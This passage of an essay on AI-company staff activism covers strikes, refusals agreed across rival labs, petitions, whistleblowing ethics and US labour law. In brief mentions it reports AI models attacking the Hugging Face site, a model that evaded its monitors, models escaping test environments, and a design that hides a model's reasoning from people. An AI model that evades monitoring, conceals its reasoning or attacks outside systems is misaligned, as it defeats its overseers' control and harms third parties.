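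In May, OpenAI staff pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about its links to the committee at a tense meeting, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a draft public statement saying that OpenAI had given nothing to any such committee and that its employees' political activities were their own. By early October Brockman had called off the second donation, saying that the committee had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* and credited the staff with the reversal.

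They achieved this by arguing while they kept working. But their request was easy to grant. The Brockmans would have made the second donation, so OpenAI lost no revenue when they withdrew it, and the committee kept the first $25 million. The June statement pleased several employees even though it left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the committee. Internal objectors can be satisfied too soon because they depend on the company for information.

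Google's staff had tried much the same methods, without success, against contracts worth far more to the company. If strikers had to try everything else first, they could never strike, because they could always write another petition. It is more reasonable to ask them to first try whatever has a real chance of working in time. At DeepMind, a ballot expected within months is one such method, and an employee could reasonably decline to join a research strike before it. A colleague who believes that Gemini is already helping to kill civilians may think that is too long to wait. If the union wins and Google still won't discuss the contracts, the case for waiting will be much weaker.

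The same test gives a different result for a dangerous training run that will finish in two weeks. If staff ask for a delay and the company refuses, they may have no time to try anything else.

### Refusals agreed between rival companies

Executives often answer a demand for restraint by saying that a competitor would go ahead anyway. In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that employees respond by forming an organisation at each company, which needn't be an officially recognised union. The organisations would agree with one another on work that their members would refuse.

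Its example is the looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. This lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it. Suppose OpenAI's managers order researchers to build one. The researchers' organisation objects, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first. The organisation then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if their own company tried to build one. If they say yes, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will gain from the refusal.

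Refusing one technique at two companies requires less agreement than the conditional pledge proposed in May, which needed researchers at seven companies to stop all capabilities work. If each company's staff had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 49% for two companies and about 8% for seven. People who refuse only one technique can also still do the rest of their jobs, so more of them are able to join.

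The agreement would also protect less, because Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer. This limit is acknowledged in the proposal, along with the hope that a deal between two leading companies might become an industry standard or a starting point for governments. The deal would be difficult to check because OpenAI's researchers can't see what Anthropic is building, and an Anthropic employee who told them might be giving away a trade secret. Each group would have to trust the other to speak up if its own company broke the agreement.

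The staff also risk acting for their employers. Two chief executives who cannot legally agree to slow down together might be glad to have their employees do it for them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that its example may be on the edge of the law for this reason. A joiner should want to know whether the refusal came from colleagues or from an executive who wanted an excuse to slow down. The democratic objection is also stronger here than against a strike at one company, because rival firms' staff acting together could leave a government with nobody else to ask.

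The proposal is useful even to employees who trust their managers. Companies find it hard to make believable promises about safety because nobody inside can hold them to what they say. If an employee organisation would protest publicly when a promise was broken, the company's promises would be more believable. The organisation could start with a modest request, such as a date by which outside evaluators will have the access the company offered them.

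### Work that strikers should keep doing

Sofia Liguori thought AI companies couldn't withstand strikes because their systems need continuous maintenance. Some of that maintenance only keeps customers happy, but some keeps people safe, and strikers shouldn't withhold the safety work to put pressure on anyone.

Hospitals have far more experience of this problem than AI companies. *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies of hospital deaths, covering 768,918 admissions and 7,191 deaths during strikes by doctors, nurses and other staff. The risk of death during strikes was 0.91 times the risk in comparison periods (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.31), so the data are compatible with anything from a 37% lower risk to a 31% higher one. Essex and colleagues found no evidence of a significant effect, but they rated the certainty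 of the evidence as very low, and the individual studies disagreed widely.

One of the larger studies found that 50 nurses' strikes in New York State between 1984 and 2004 raised deaths in hospital by 18.3%. Death counts alone can be misleading. Another study found that deaths at a hospital in Mombasa, Kenya, fell by 37.5% during a 14-day strike, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient nearly doubled. The patients who still came may have been sicker than usual, and some of those who stayed away may have died at home or in other hospitals.

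Many of the hospitals had also prepared for the strikes. When junior doctors in England went on strike, senior doctors covered the wards and emergency admissions, and hospitals cancelled most outpatient clinics. The review is therefore some evidence that strikes with good emergency cover need not kill patients, but it gives little reason to think that strikes without such cover would be safe.

An AI company may have less cover during a strike than a hospital does. If the four people who understand a monitoring system all strike, there may be no senior colleague who can take over. The people at risk may also be outsiders who don't know about the strike. Hugging Face would have been in that position if OpenAI's incident responders had stopped work the week its models attacked the site.

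| Work | May strikers withhold it? |
|---|---|
| Training a more capable version of a product | Yes. Users keep the version they have |
| New features and demonstrations for customers | Yes |
| Safety tests on a model awaiting release | Only if the company will delay the release until someone has done them |
| Monitoring a running model, or protecting it from thieves | Only if others can take over, or the company first shuts the model down |
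| Responding to an attack or an escape | No |

If safety testers strike, the company may delay the model's release until they return, which may be what they wanted. But it may instead release the model without their testing, which makes the release more dangerous. Testers should find out which is more likely before they join.

Managers have a motive to describe every task as critical, so strikers can ask for themselves whether someone could suffer serious harm during the strike if a task went undone, and whether anyone still at work could do it. They should agree on the list of critical tasks before they walk out, give managers notice, and leave a phone number that someone will answer. If the strikers offer to cover those tasks and the company refuses but keeps running the model, the company bears most of the responsibility for an accident, though the strikers would still have a duty to come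 back and help.

### Open refusal and covert poor work

After OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, an online post in March 2026 urged the company's employees to keep their jobs but stop doing good work. It suggested that they overlook bugs, approve AI-written code without proper review, and blame any problems on people who had recently resigned. The post started an argument about whether this would be a legitimate protest.

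Its defenders said that an employment contract requires employees to do particular tasks, not to be devoted to the company's interests, and that OpenAI had betrayed its staff's trust first by abandoning the charitable aims that had attracted many of them. Critics answered that colleagues rely on each other to make an effort, and that anyone who thinks OpenAI is harmful can resign and easily find other work. Some people on both sides accepted working to rule, in which employees do exactly what their contracts require.

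Employees don't owe their employer enthusiasm, but pretending to review code is different, because it makes colleagues believe that someone has checked the code when nobody has. It may also expose users to security holes they don't know about. It is useless for bargaining too, because managers who don't know that a protest is happening can't end it by making concessions. Covert poor work can therefore damage a company for years without changing its policy.

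Secrecy also removes the need for other people's agreement, which guards against bad judgment. An open strike usually fails if few people agree with it, but one engineer who has misjudged the company can introduce faults alone. The damage would be greatest in safety research, where colleagues might rely on a test that someone had deliberately done badly. Managers who suspected this would also have a reason to distrust honest results they found inconvenient.

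Some circumstances justify covert sabotage. Forced labourers in German arms factories during the Second World War, for example, could neither resign nor refuse openly. An AI researcher with savings can do either. A colleague whose visa depends on the job has fewer options, but she can still ask for a transfer, or work to rule and admit it if her manager asks.

### When a joiner may leave

People who join a strike agree to stop work for a particular aim. If the organisers change that aim, they can't hold the joiners to the new one, which the joiners never agreed to. Suppose an engineer stops work to obtain an independent review of a model, and in the second week the organisers also demand that the company cancel its military contracts. She may go back to work if she thinks those contracts are defensible or has no opinion about them.

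A union's demands can shrink as well as grow. If Google offered DeepMind's staff more holiday and a grievance procedure, some members might want to accept, although others had joined to end military work. A member who joined to end military work could fairly refuse to strike for longer holidays. She would have less to complain about if the union had explained from the start that a majority would decide which offers to take, because by joining she would have accepted that she might lose a vote. She would then have a reason to put up with small changes she dislikes, but a majority still couldn't oblige her to strike for something she thinks is wrong.

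New facts can also release her, such as when the company grants the original demand or the log that prompted the protest turns out to show a harmless fault. She should leave if organisers break the agreement on emergency cover and she can't persuade them to restore it. If her savings run out sooner than she expected, she may return to work even if she hasn't changed her mind, but she ought to give the real reason. A private offer of promotion is a bad reason to leave, because the company is paying her to weaken colleagues who are still without pay.

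How a worker leaves a strike matters because other people have relied on her. If a strike needs 300 people and has 304, five unannounced departures would leave the rest losing pay for a strike that can no longer succeed. She should tell the organisers before she tells her manager, and give them a few days' notice unless remaining on strike would be dangerous or wrong. When she returns to work, she has the same duties to the strikers as colleagues who never joined, and she should also keep what she heard at their meetings confidential.

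## Signing a joint statement or backing a disclosure

People may quote a public letter under a signer's name years after she has stopped agreeing with it, whereas a striker who changes her mind can go back to work. Even when a letter reveals nothing secret, a signer needs to know what readers will take her signature to mean.

### What a signer vouches for

The strictest view is that a signer vouches for every sentence, like a witness signing a police statement. Few joint letters could meet that standard, because a thousand people seldom agree on an entire text. The loosest view is that she is only saying she is worried, but a reader who sees her name under a sentence about an escaped model will assume that she believes it.

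People who debated the March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in AI training disagreed about whether to support a statement they only partly agreed with. One wanted a pause but wouldn't sign because the letter contained too many lines they wouldn't say themselves. Another thought the letter was imperfect but worth supporting for its main request.

Readers mostly take a signature as support for a letter's facts and its request, and assume the drafters chose the adjectives. A signer should therefore want what the letter asks for and believe the factual claims that support it, but she can accept wording she wouldn't have picked. An engineer who thinks the model never left its test environment shouldn't sign a letter claiming that it did, even if she wants the review it demands. But she can sign a letter that calls a test result "alarming" if she would have written "worrying".

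The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives a different account of what people do when they state something together. In work going back to *On Social Facts* (1989), she argues that a group believes something when its members have a *joint commitment* to believe it as a body. Each member has openly shown that they are ready to be committed, and none can cancel the commitment alone. From then on, they owe it to one another to speak as members of a body that holds the view, though they may privately disagree. If a committee has agreed that its budget is sound and one member tells outsiders that it isn't, the others can rebuke her unless she makes clear that she is speaking for herself.

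Gilbert's account explains why signers feel let down when one of them mocks the letter a week later. It fits a conditional pledge well, since colleagues may give up their pay in reliance on it. But strangers who fill in a web form have agreed to much less than a committee has, and nobody told them they would need the others' permission to leave. A signer can withdraw on her own, but she owes an explanation to anyone who signed because she did.

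### The petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition of about 150 words. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

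The signers asked for a way to slow AI development, but Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment.

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The signers include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Dario Amodei signed, as did four other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

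Seventy of the 1,134 signatories added comments, which show how differently people can read the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly managed attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. All three could sign honestly because each wanted tools for pacing AI.

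Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that the statement's wording was too soft. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of their test environments, while many signers meant machines replacing humanity. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people sign without accepting a particular view of the danger.

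Zvi's defence holds when signers differ over the size of the danger, since people with very different fears can want the same tools, but it is less convincing when they differ over the request itself. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what deliberate pacing meant. Nobody can tell from the number of signatures how many signers would support an actual slowdown.

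### When the chief executive signs too

Anthropic publicly supported the petition, so its employees were hardly defying management by signing. OpenAI endorsed it as well. The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google gave a general statement about developing AI safely, which Metz and Ghaffary quote in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

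A signature that pleases the employer takes little courage, so it is weaker evidence of strong conviction. Zvi cites an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI laboratory. Amodei's example may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI. More than 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed, so an employee who didn't sign would not have stood out. A manager who has signed should still avoid asking her team whether they have.

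If OpenAI helped to write the text, it was one of the petition's initiators. Altman may have meant only that the company made a few edits. But an employee who believed she was joining an independent appeal by staff could fairly complain if the organisers knew of the company's part and didn't tell her. Employees can ask who drafted a letter before signing it.

The employee can also ask whom the request helps. A company that fears falling behind if it alone slows down benefits when a government restrains everyone. That is the purpose of coordination, so it doesn't count against the petition. But leading companies might also use new rules to hold back smaller rivals. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed letting companies capture their regulators. One test is whether she would want the same rules if her company were in fifth place.

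Chief executives can sign a general warning without changing anything they do. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. TIME reported that the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. The statement was short enough to leave little room for misunderstanding, but it required nothing of the companies, and they went on competing.

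The July petition was a request to a government, so Amodei's signature did not commit Anthropic to slow down. Jacob Coxon signed the same text and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. An employee who wants her own company to change has to ask it separately, and she can quote the chief executive's signature when she does. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, urged laboratories in his comment to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

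### What signers owe afterwards

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* described themselves as employees of frontier AI companies. Some lead the training of new models, others are recruiters, and one is a content producer at Meta. All of them are entitled to sign, but a newspaper reader may assume they are all specialists. A recruiter who gives an interview about the petition should say that she has no first-hand knowledge of the models. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, gave readers a better way to judge her expertise by citing her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software.

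Signers should also correct people who misstate what they signed. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. That overstates their request, and Hadfield would have good reason to object if a campaigner cited his name in support of an immediate slowdown.

If a factual claim in a letter turns out to be false, a signer should ask the organisers to correct it publicly. If they refuse, she should take her name off and explain why to the same audience, because people who have already read the letter won't notice a quiet deletion. Someone whose signature led fifty colleagues to sign has a stronger duty to do this than the last colleague who joined. If a signer has only changed her opinion, she need only stop promoting the letter and give her present view when someone asks.

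### De George's conditions for disclosure

Someone who backs a disclosure also helps to break a confidence, so she needs a stronger justification than a signer does. The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions in the early 1980s, when he was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. On his account, employees may go public if:

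1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. They have reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and they have exhausted the other channels inside the company, going as far as the board if necessary.

They have a duty to go public if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
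5. They have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

De George's list is too lenient in permitting an employee to accuse a company publicly without documented evidence. It can also be too strict, because an employee who must first take the concern all the way to the board may not reach it until after the model's release.

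De George had in mind the person who acts first. Suppose instead that a tester has already given a reporter ten pages of a forty-page report on a model that evaded its monitors. The company says the pages are misleading out of context. The reporter asks another tester, who has read the whole report, whether the ten pages represent it fairly.

She doesn't have to repeat all of her colleague's internal complaints. If he took the same evidence to the same managers and they refused to act, a second refusal would only use up time. But she needs to know whether he told them and what he said. She should try again if she has evidence that he lacked, or if the publicity has made the board willing to listen. She should also check that the danger remains, because the company may have withdrawn the model since the leak.

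Whether the tester's confirmation adds enough to justify the breach depends on how many others have already confirmed the pages. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the pages are fair, and that the tester is four times as likely to confirm them if they are fair as if they are not. Her confirmation raises the probability to 80%. If three equally reliable colleagues had independently confirmed the pages first, the probability would already be about 98.5%, and she would raise it only to 99.6%. She would then be breaking the same promise to achieve almost nothing.

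If a newspaper has published a company's internal documents and the company disputes them, an employee can't justify confirming them to a reporter on the grounds that everybody already knows. Readers have only an allegation, and her confirmation would turn it into an established fact, which is why the reporter called her. If the company has admitted that the documents are genuine and fair, she gives little away by agreeing.

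### Three sources of a duty to speak

The philosopher Michael Davis thought De George had started in the wrong place. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he pointed out that whistleblowers usually suffer badly and seldom prevent the harm, and that some reveal wrongs when there is no longer any harm to prevent. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly had opposed the launch in 1986 and later told the presidential commission what had happened, when it was too late to save the seven astronauts.

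Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, people must reveal what they learned through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily if they believe that the organisation, though otherwise legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong and that their work will contribute to that wrong if they stay silent. Both beliefs must be justified and true. They don't have to show that speaking out will succeed.

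Whether someone should join a colleague's disclosure depends largely on whether her silence would contribute to the wrongdoing. If the company defends its model by citing her team's tests, she helps to mislead the public by saying nothing. If she had nothing to do with the tests and found the report on a printer, Davis's theory gives her no duty to speak, even if she is the only person who could confirm it. De George's concern with harm explains why that is hard to accept when lives are at stake.

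In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019), Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola base the duty to blow the whistle on a person's role in an organisation, and reject the picture of whistleblowing as a heroic last resort. They argue that members of an organisation hold their powers for particular purposes and owe one another an account of how they use them. When someone uses a role in a way that its purpose can't justify, the others have a duty to report it so that the organisation can correct itself. They should normally report internally first, and go outside when the internal channels don't work.

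On this view, a manager who hides a failed safety test from the board has misused his position, and the employee who found the report on the printer has a duty to report him. She still has that duty if a colleague has already complained, though she may meet it by confirming what the colleague said. The account is less useful when no one has abused a role. If the board sees the results, follows the company's rules and openly approves a dangerous release, the main objection is to the danger, so an employee would have to rely on De George or Davis. Disputes at AI companies are often like this, because executives and staff may have the same evidence but disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

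### The "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he confirmed on 11 May that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement and had given up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the shares were worth between $1.7 million and $2 million. He wasn't yet sure what criticism he would want to make, and the agreement he signed when he joined still bound him to confidentiality.

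On 17 May Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees to criticise the company or even mention the agreement, and that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said the next day that OpenAI would not take anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the provisions. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them.

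Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, then helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Its thirteen signatories were eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people with ties to Google DeepMind. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while many dangers of AI did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies for four promises and revealed no secrets.

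| What the signers asked companies to promise | What changed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|
| Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay | OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit agreements and promised to release former employees unless the clause bound both sides. Anthropic dropped similar terms and said it would not enforce old ones |
| To provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline that it had opened that spring |
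| To let staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets | By October 2024 OpenAI had published a policy that forbids retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies |
| Not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed | No comparable promise |

Before the letter came out, OpenAI had already promised to drop its clause, so the credit for that belongs mainly to Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting. The letter's thirteen signatories built on that success to ask for more. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google didn't answer reporters' questions. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's old agreements, and AIWI knows of five who have said the company released them.

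The fourth promise is the most contentious, and the signers limited it. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. A company could still object that the employee would decide when the process had failed. De George's conditions also leave that decision to the employee, so he asks for evidence that would convince an impartial observer before he calls disclosure a duty.

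### DeepMind's lifelong clause

A duty of confidentiality protects information that a company may have good reason to keep secret, whereas a non-disparagement clause protects the company's reputation. Such a clause can forbid a former employee from repeating criticism that newspapers have already published. It can also prevent someone from signing a joint statement that contains no secrets. Defamation law already gives employers much of the protection they may fairly want from malicious former employees, without banning honest criticism.

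On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori told the BBC about DeepMind's clause, and Andreas Kirsch posted its wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He had raised the clause in a formal complaint in September, but nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. After these disclosures, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Two current employees spoke anonymously to the *Washington Post*, which also reviewed a contract.

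These two employees had a good case for joining the disclosure. Kirsch had already tried an internal channel, so they had little reason to repeat his complaint and wait another month. By joining, they showed that the clause affected people still at the laboratory, not only two who had left. Disclosing a contract term reveals no dangerous technical detail. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one of them told the *Post* that staff warnings are often the only way the public learns of possible harms.

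Google's first concessions left existing contracts unchanged, and for new recruits it removed only the part of the non-disparagement clause that applies after they leave. By 1 December, Steinhorn reports, the company was looking into amending existing contracts too. Liguori objected that "criticism is not disparagement." British law already overrides such clauses for some public-interest disclosures, but one employee thought an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people.

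Employees who signed such a clause made a promise, and some may feel bound by it. The promise is less binding if they never noticed the clause or had no real chance to refuse it. OpenAI's version was worse in this respect because people had to sign it to keep shares they had already earned. A promise to protect a company's image cannot oblige someone to hide a serious danger from the people it threatens. AIWI notes that only Anthropic received full marks in the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index for stating that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Google scored 7 out of 10, nine months before the public learned of DeepMind's clause.

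### What remains confidential after a leak

Each further release needs its own justification, because it may do harm that the first did not. The tester's leak of ten pages therefore doesn't justify his colleague in publishing the other thirty. If the company claims that the missing pages change the meaning of the leaked ones, she can often say whether they do without releasing them.

| Material | What a second discloser may do |
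|---|---|
| A finding the company has admitted | Discuss it, without adding new details |
| Leaked pages whose fairness the company disputes | Confirm or correct them, if the danger and her evidence justify it |
| The rest of the report | Reveal only what people need to understand the danger |
| The method the model used to evade its monitors | Give it only to people who can fix the fault or assess it securely |
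| Colleagues' private messages and personal details | Leave them out, unless a colleague agrees or they are themselves essential evidence of the wrong |
| The identity of the first source | Protect it |

Some of this material may be safe to give to a regulator but not to a newspaper. A regulator with the right powers can demand the whole report, question the company and keep dangerous details secret. An independent evaluator may already be able to see the evidence. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the access Amodei proposed in September for outside evaluators covers internal systems, training and safety practices. With that kind of access, an employee could tell an evaluator where to look instead of taking documents out of the building.

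Six companies promised outside assessments that month in an accord with the White House. They also agreed that an independent committee of each board should receive the assessors' reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. These commitments are voluntary, and an assessor who finds a danger may have no power to stop a release. Employees should get written permission before sharing anything with an evaluator, since OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October disagree about what the researchers were allowed to share with outsiders. Going to the press becomes a better choice when the responsible bodies have ignored the warning or can't act in time.

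### Signing with or without a name

About half of the thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. By comparison, fewer than a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, which two of the main employers had endorsed, were anonymous. Paul reports that Kirsch has said colleagues at DeepMind were afraid to speak about safety and military uses because of their contracts.

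Readers can look up a named signer's expertise and interests, ask her what she saw, and hold her to what she said. Her name may also encourage colleagues who trust her to sign. An anonymous signer adds to the total but gives the letter little authority, and readers have to trust that the organisers checked that she exists and hasn't signed twice. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement verified signers by email or personal contact. A signer can also withhold her name from the public but give it to an organiser or lawyer, which protects her from casual retaliation as long as the list is secure.

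Named support isn't always braver or more useful than anonymous support. A junior engineer on a visa may risk a lot by signing anonymously, while a chief scientist risks very little by signing a petition that the company has endorsed. A disclosure backed by documents may not need a named source. If it rests on the source's word alone, a reporter or regulator at least needs to know who she is and how she got the information.

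Anonymity can also move the risk onto other people. If only three employees had access to the report and one of them confirms it anonymously, the company will suspect all three. Before she speaks, the tester should consider who else the company might blame, and whether she would come forward if it dismissed one of them for what she did.

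## What the law protects

American law protects researchers who strike for a bigger bonus more than researchers who strike to stop a dangerous training run, though few people would consider the bonus the better cause. Legislators wrote most of these rules to settle disputes between workers and employers, so an employee can't use them to decide whether she ought to join a protest.

The law still affects her decision. If her employer can't legally dismiss her for signing a letter, she sacrifices less by signing, and her colleagues have more right to expect her to sign rather than leave it to others. But a legal right often gets her only compensation, or her old job back, after a long case. Andrias notes that American employers can delay recognising a union for years and face almost no penalties for illegally firing organisers.

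### Mutual aid in American law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. *The Right to Strike*, guidance from the Board's general counsel, cites a 1962 case in which workers walked out of a non-union plant because it was too cold. The Supreme Court upheld the Board's decision that the company could not fire them for walking out.

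The Act protects employees who join a collective action as well as those who start it. A Vermont software company fired an employee who had created a spreadsheet for sharing salaries, then fired three colleagues who had commented on the dismissal in chats. The Board found all four firings illegal, and in May 2026 a federal appeals court enforced part of its order, according to a summary by the NLRB (2026).

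The Act doesn't protect many senior people, who are often the signatories that impress readers most. The NLRB's *Are You Covered?* lists supervisors and independent contractors among those excluded. FindLaw's *NLRB Clarifies Definition Of Supervisor* explains that a supervisor is anyone with authority to hire, discharge or reward other employees, or "responsibly to direct them", if this takes independent judgement. A research lead who assigns work to four colleagues might be a supervisor without realising it. The directors and vice presidents who signed Google's letter in April 2026 were probably supervisors too.

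Some companies may be outside the Act. In 2022, engineers at SpaceX circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk's posts on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that the next day the company fired four people it identified as authors, and within weeks it fired four more after they admitted helping to draft the letter. The NLRB dropped its complaint in February 2026 because the National Mediation Board, which handles labour relations at airlines and railways, claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX. SpaceX now owns xAI, so xAI's researchers could face the same obstacle. In November an appeals court let the eight engineers sue in open court, but it relied on a law about sexual harassment that wouldn't help someone dismissed over a letter about AI safety.

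### When safety is a workplace matter

Employees can seek "mutual aid" outside their own company. In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), a Texas paper manufacturer had refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter on its premises. The newsletter opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, although the employees already earned more than the minimum. The U.S. Supreme Court held that section 7 covered both topics, because employees may try to improve their position as employees through politics or by supporting workers elsewhere. It added that the connection between an activity and employees' interests could become too "attenuated" for protection, and left the Board to decide when.

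Meta's staff petition of 2026 is an easy case. Employees objected to tracking software that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a set list of work apps and websites, according to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). The petition and the flyers advertising it cited the Act, Khaleej Times' *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* (2026) reports. Meta answered that its models need real examples of how people use computers. Even if that is a good reason for the programme, being watched at work is a working condition, so an employee who signed had a strong claim to protection. On 30 July an individual filed a charge accusing Meta of retaliating against concerted activity. The public docket, the NLRB's *Meta* (2026), lists the case as open and doesn't identify the activity.

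A case at Microsoft shows when a protest's connection to working conditions is too weak for legal protection. In 2024, two employees held a protest on the company's campus against its contracts with Israel, after security staff had repeatedly told them to move it, and Microsoft fired them. To show a connection, they pointed to a petition that included a demand about the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees. NLRB lawyers concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) that the dismissals were legal. The event's invitation had only linked to a toolkit that linked to the petition, which was months old by then. The lawyers also rejected the argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation and so reduce employees' pay, citing rulings that section 7 doesn't cover efforts to influence a company's product or general direction.

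Decker (2026) points out in *September 4, 2026* that the email doesn't bind the Board. McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* quotes a labour lawyer who thinks a Board under another administration could decide differently. But the present Board reached a similar result in April, when it upheld a charity's dismissal of an employee who had emailed about one of the charity's projects. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the Board agreed the employee's email was concerted activity, but not that it was for colleagues' mutual aid.

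Astral Codex Ten argues that many safety demands, such as whistleblower protection, audits and staffing for safety teams, are also workplace demands, and adds that self-improving AI would take researchers' jobs. The argument works for some of these demands but not others. A rough test is whether the employees' own pay, duties, safety or job security would improve if management agreed. Protection from retaliation clearly passes, as does a limit on replacing researchers with AI agents. More staff for an overworked safety team probably passes too. An outside audit, a slower release or the end of a Pentagon contract mainly changes what the company makes or whom it serves. An organiser can't make such a demand protected just by adding a line about working conditions. The Microsoft email quotes a court's warning against wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one.

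Astral Codex Ten concedes that a catastrophe threatening everybody probably wouldn't count as a working condition merely because it would also destroy the workplace. A prospective joiner should therefore check whether the letter or invitation itself makes a workplace demand, because she may have no protection if that demand appears only in an older document.

### Criticising the product

Even employees with an ordinary workplace grievance can lose their protection by attacking what their company sells. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*, concerned technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a dispute over whether an arbitrator could review dismissals, they picketed for weeks while drawing full pay. Then some of them distributed 5,000 handbills that criticised the station for showing only filmed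 programmes and no local sport, and asked whether it considered Charlotte a "second-class" city. The handbills didn't mention the dispute, and the company fired ten technicians.

The Board ordered the station to take back one of the technicians, who had neither sponsored nor distributed the handbill. It upheld the dismissal of the other nine, and the Supreme Court agreed, calling disloyalty the most "elemental" cause for dismissal. It didn't matter that the technicians hadn't deliberately misstated any facts. The Court also didn't distinguish between those who had sponsored the handbill and those who had only passed it round, so a joiner can't count on the defence that somebody else wrote the text.

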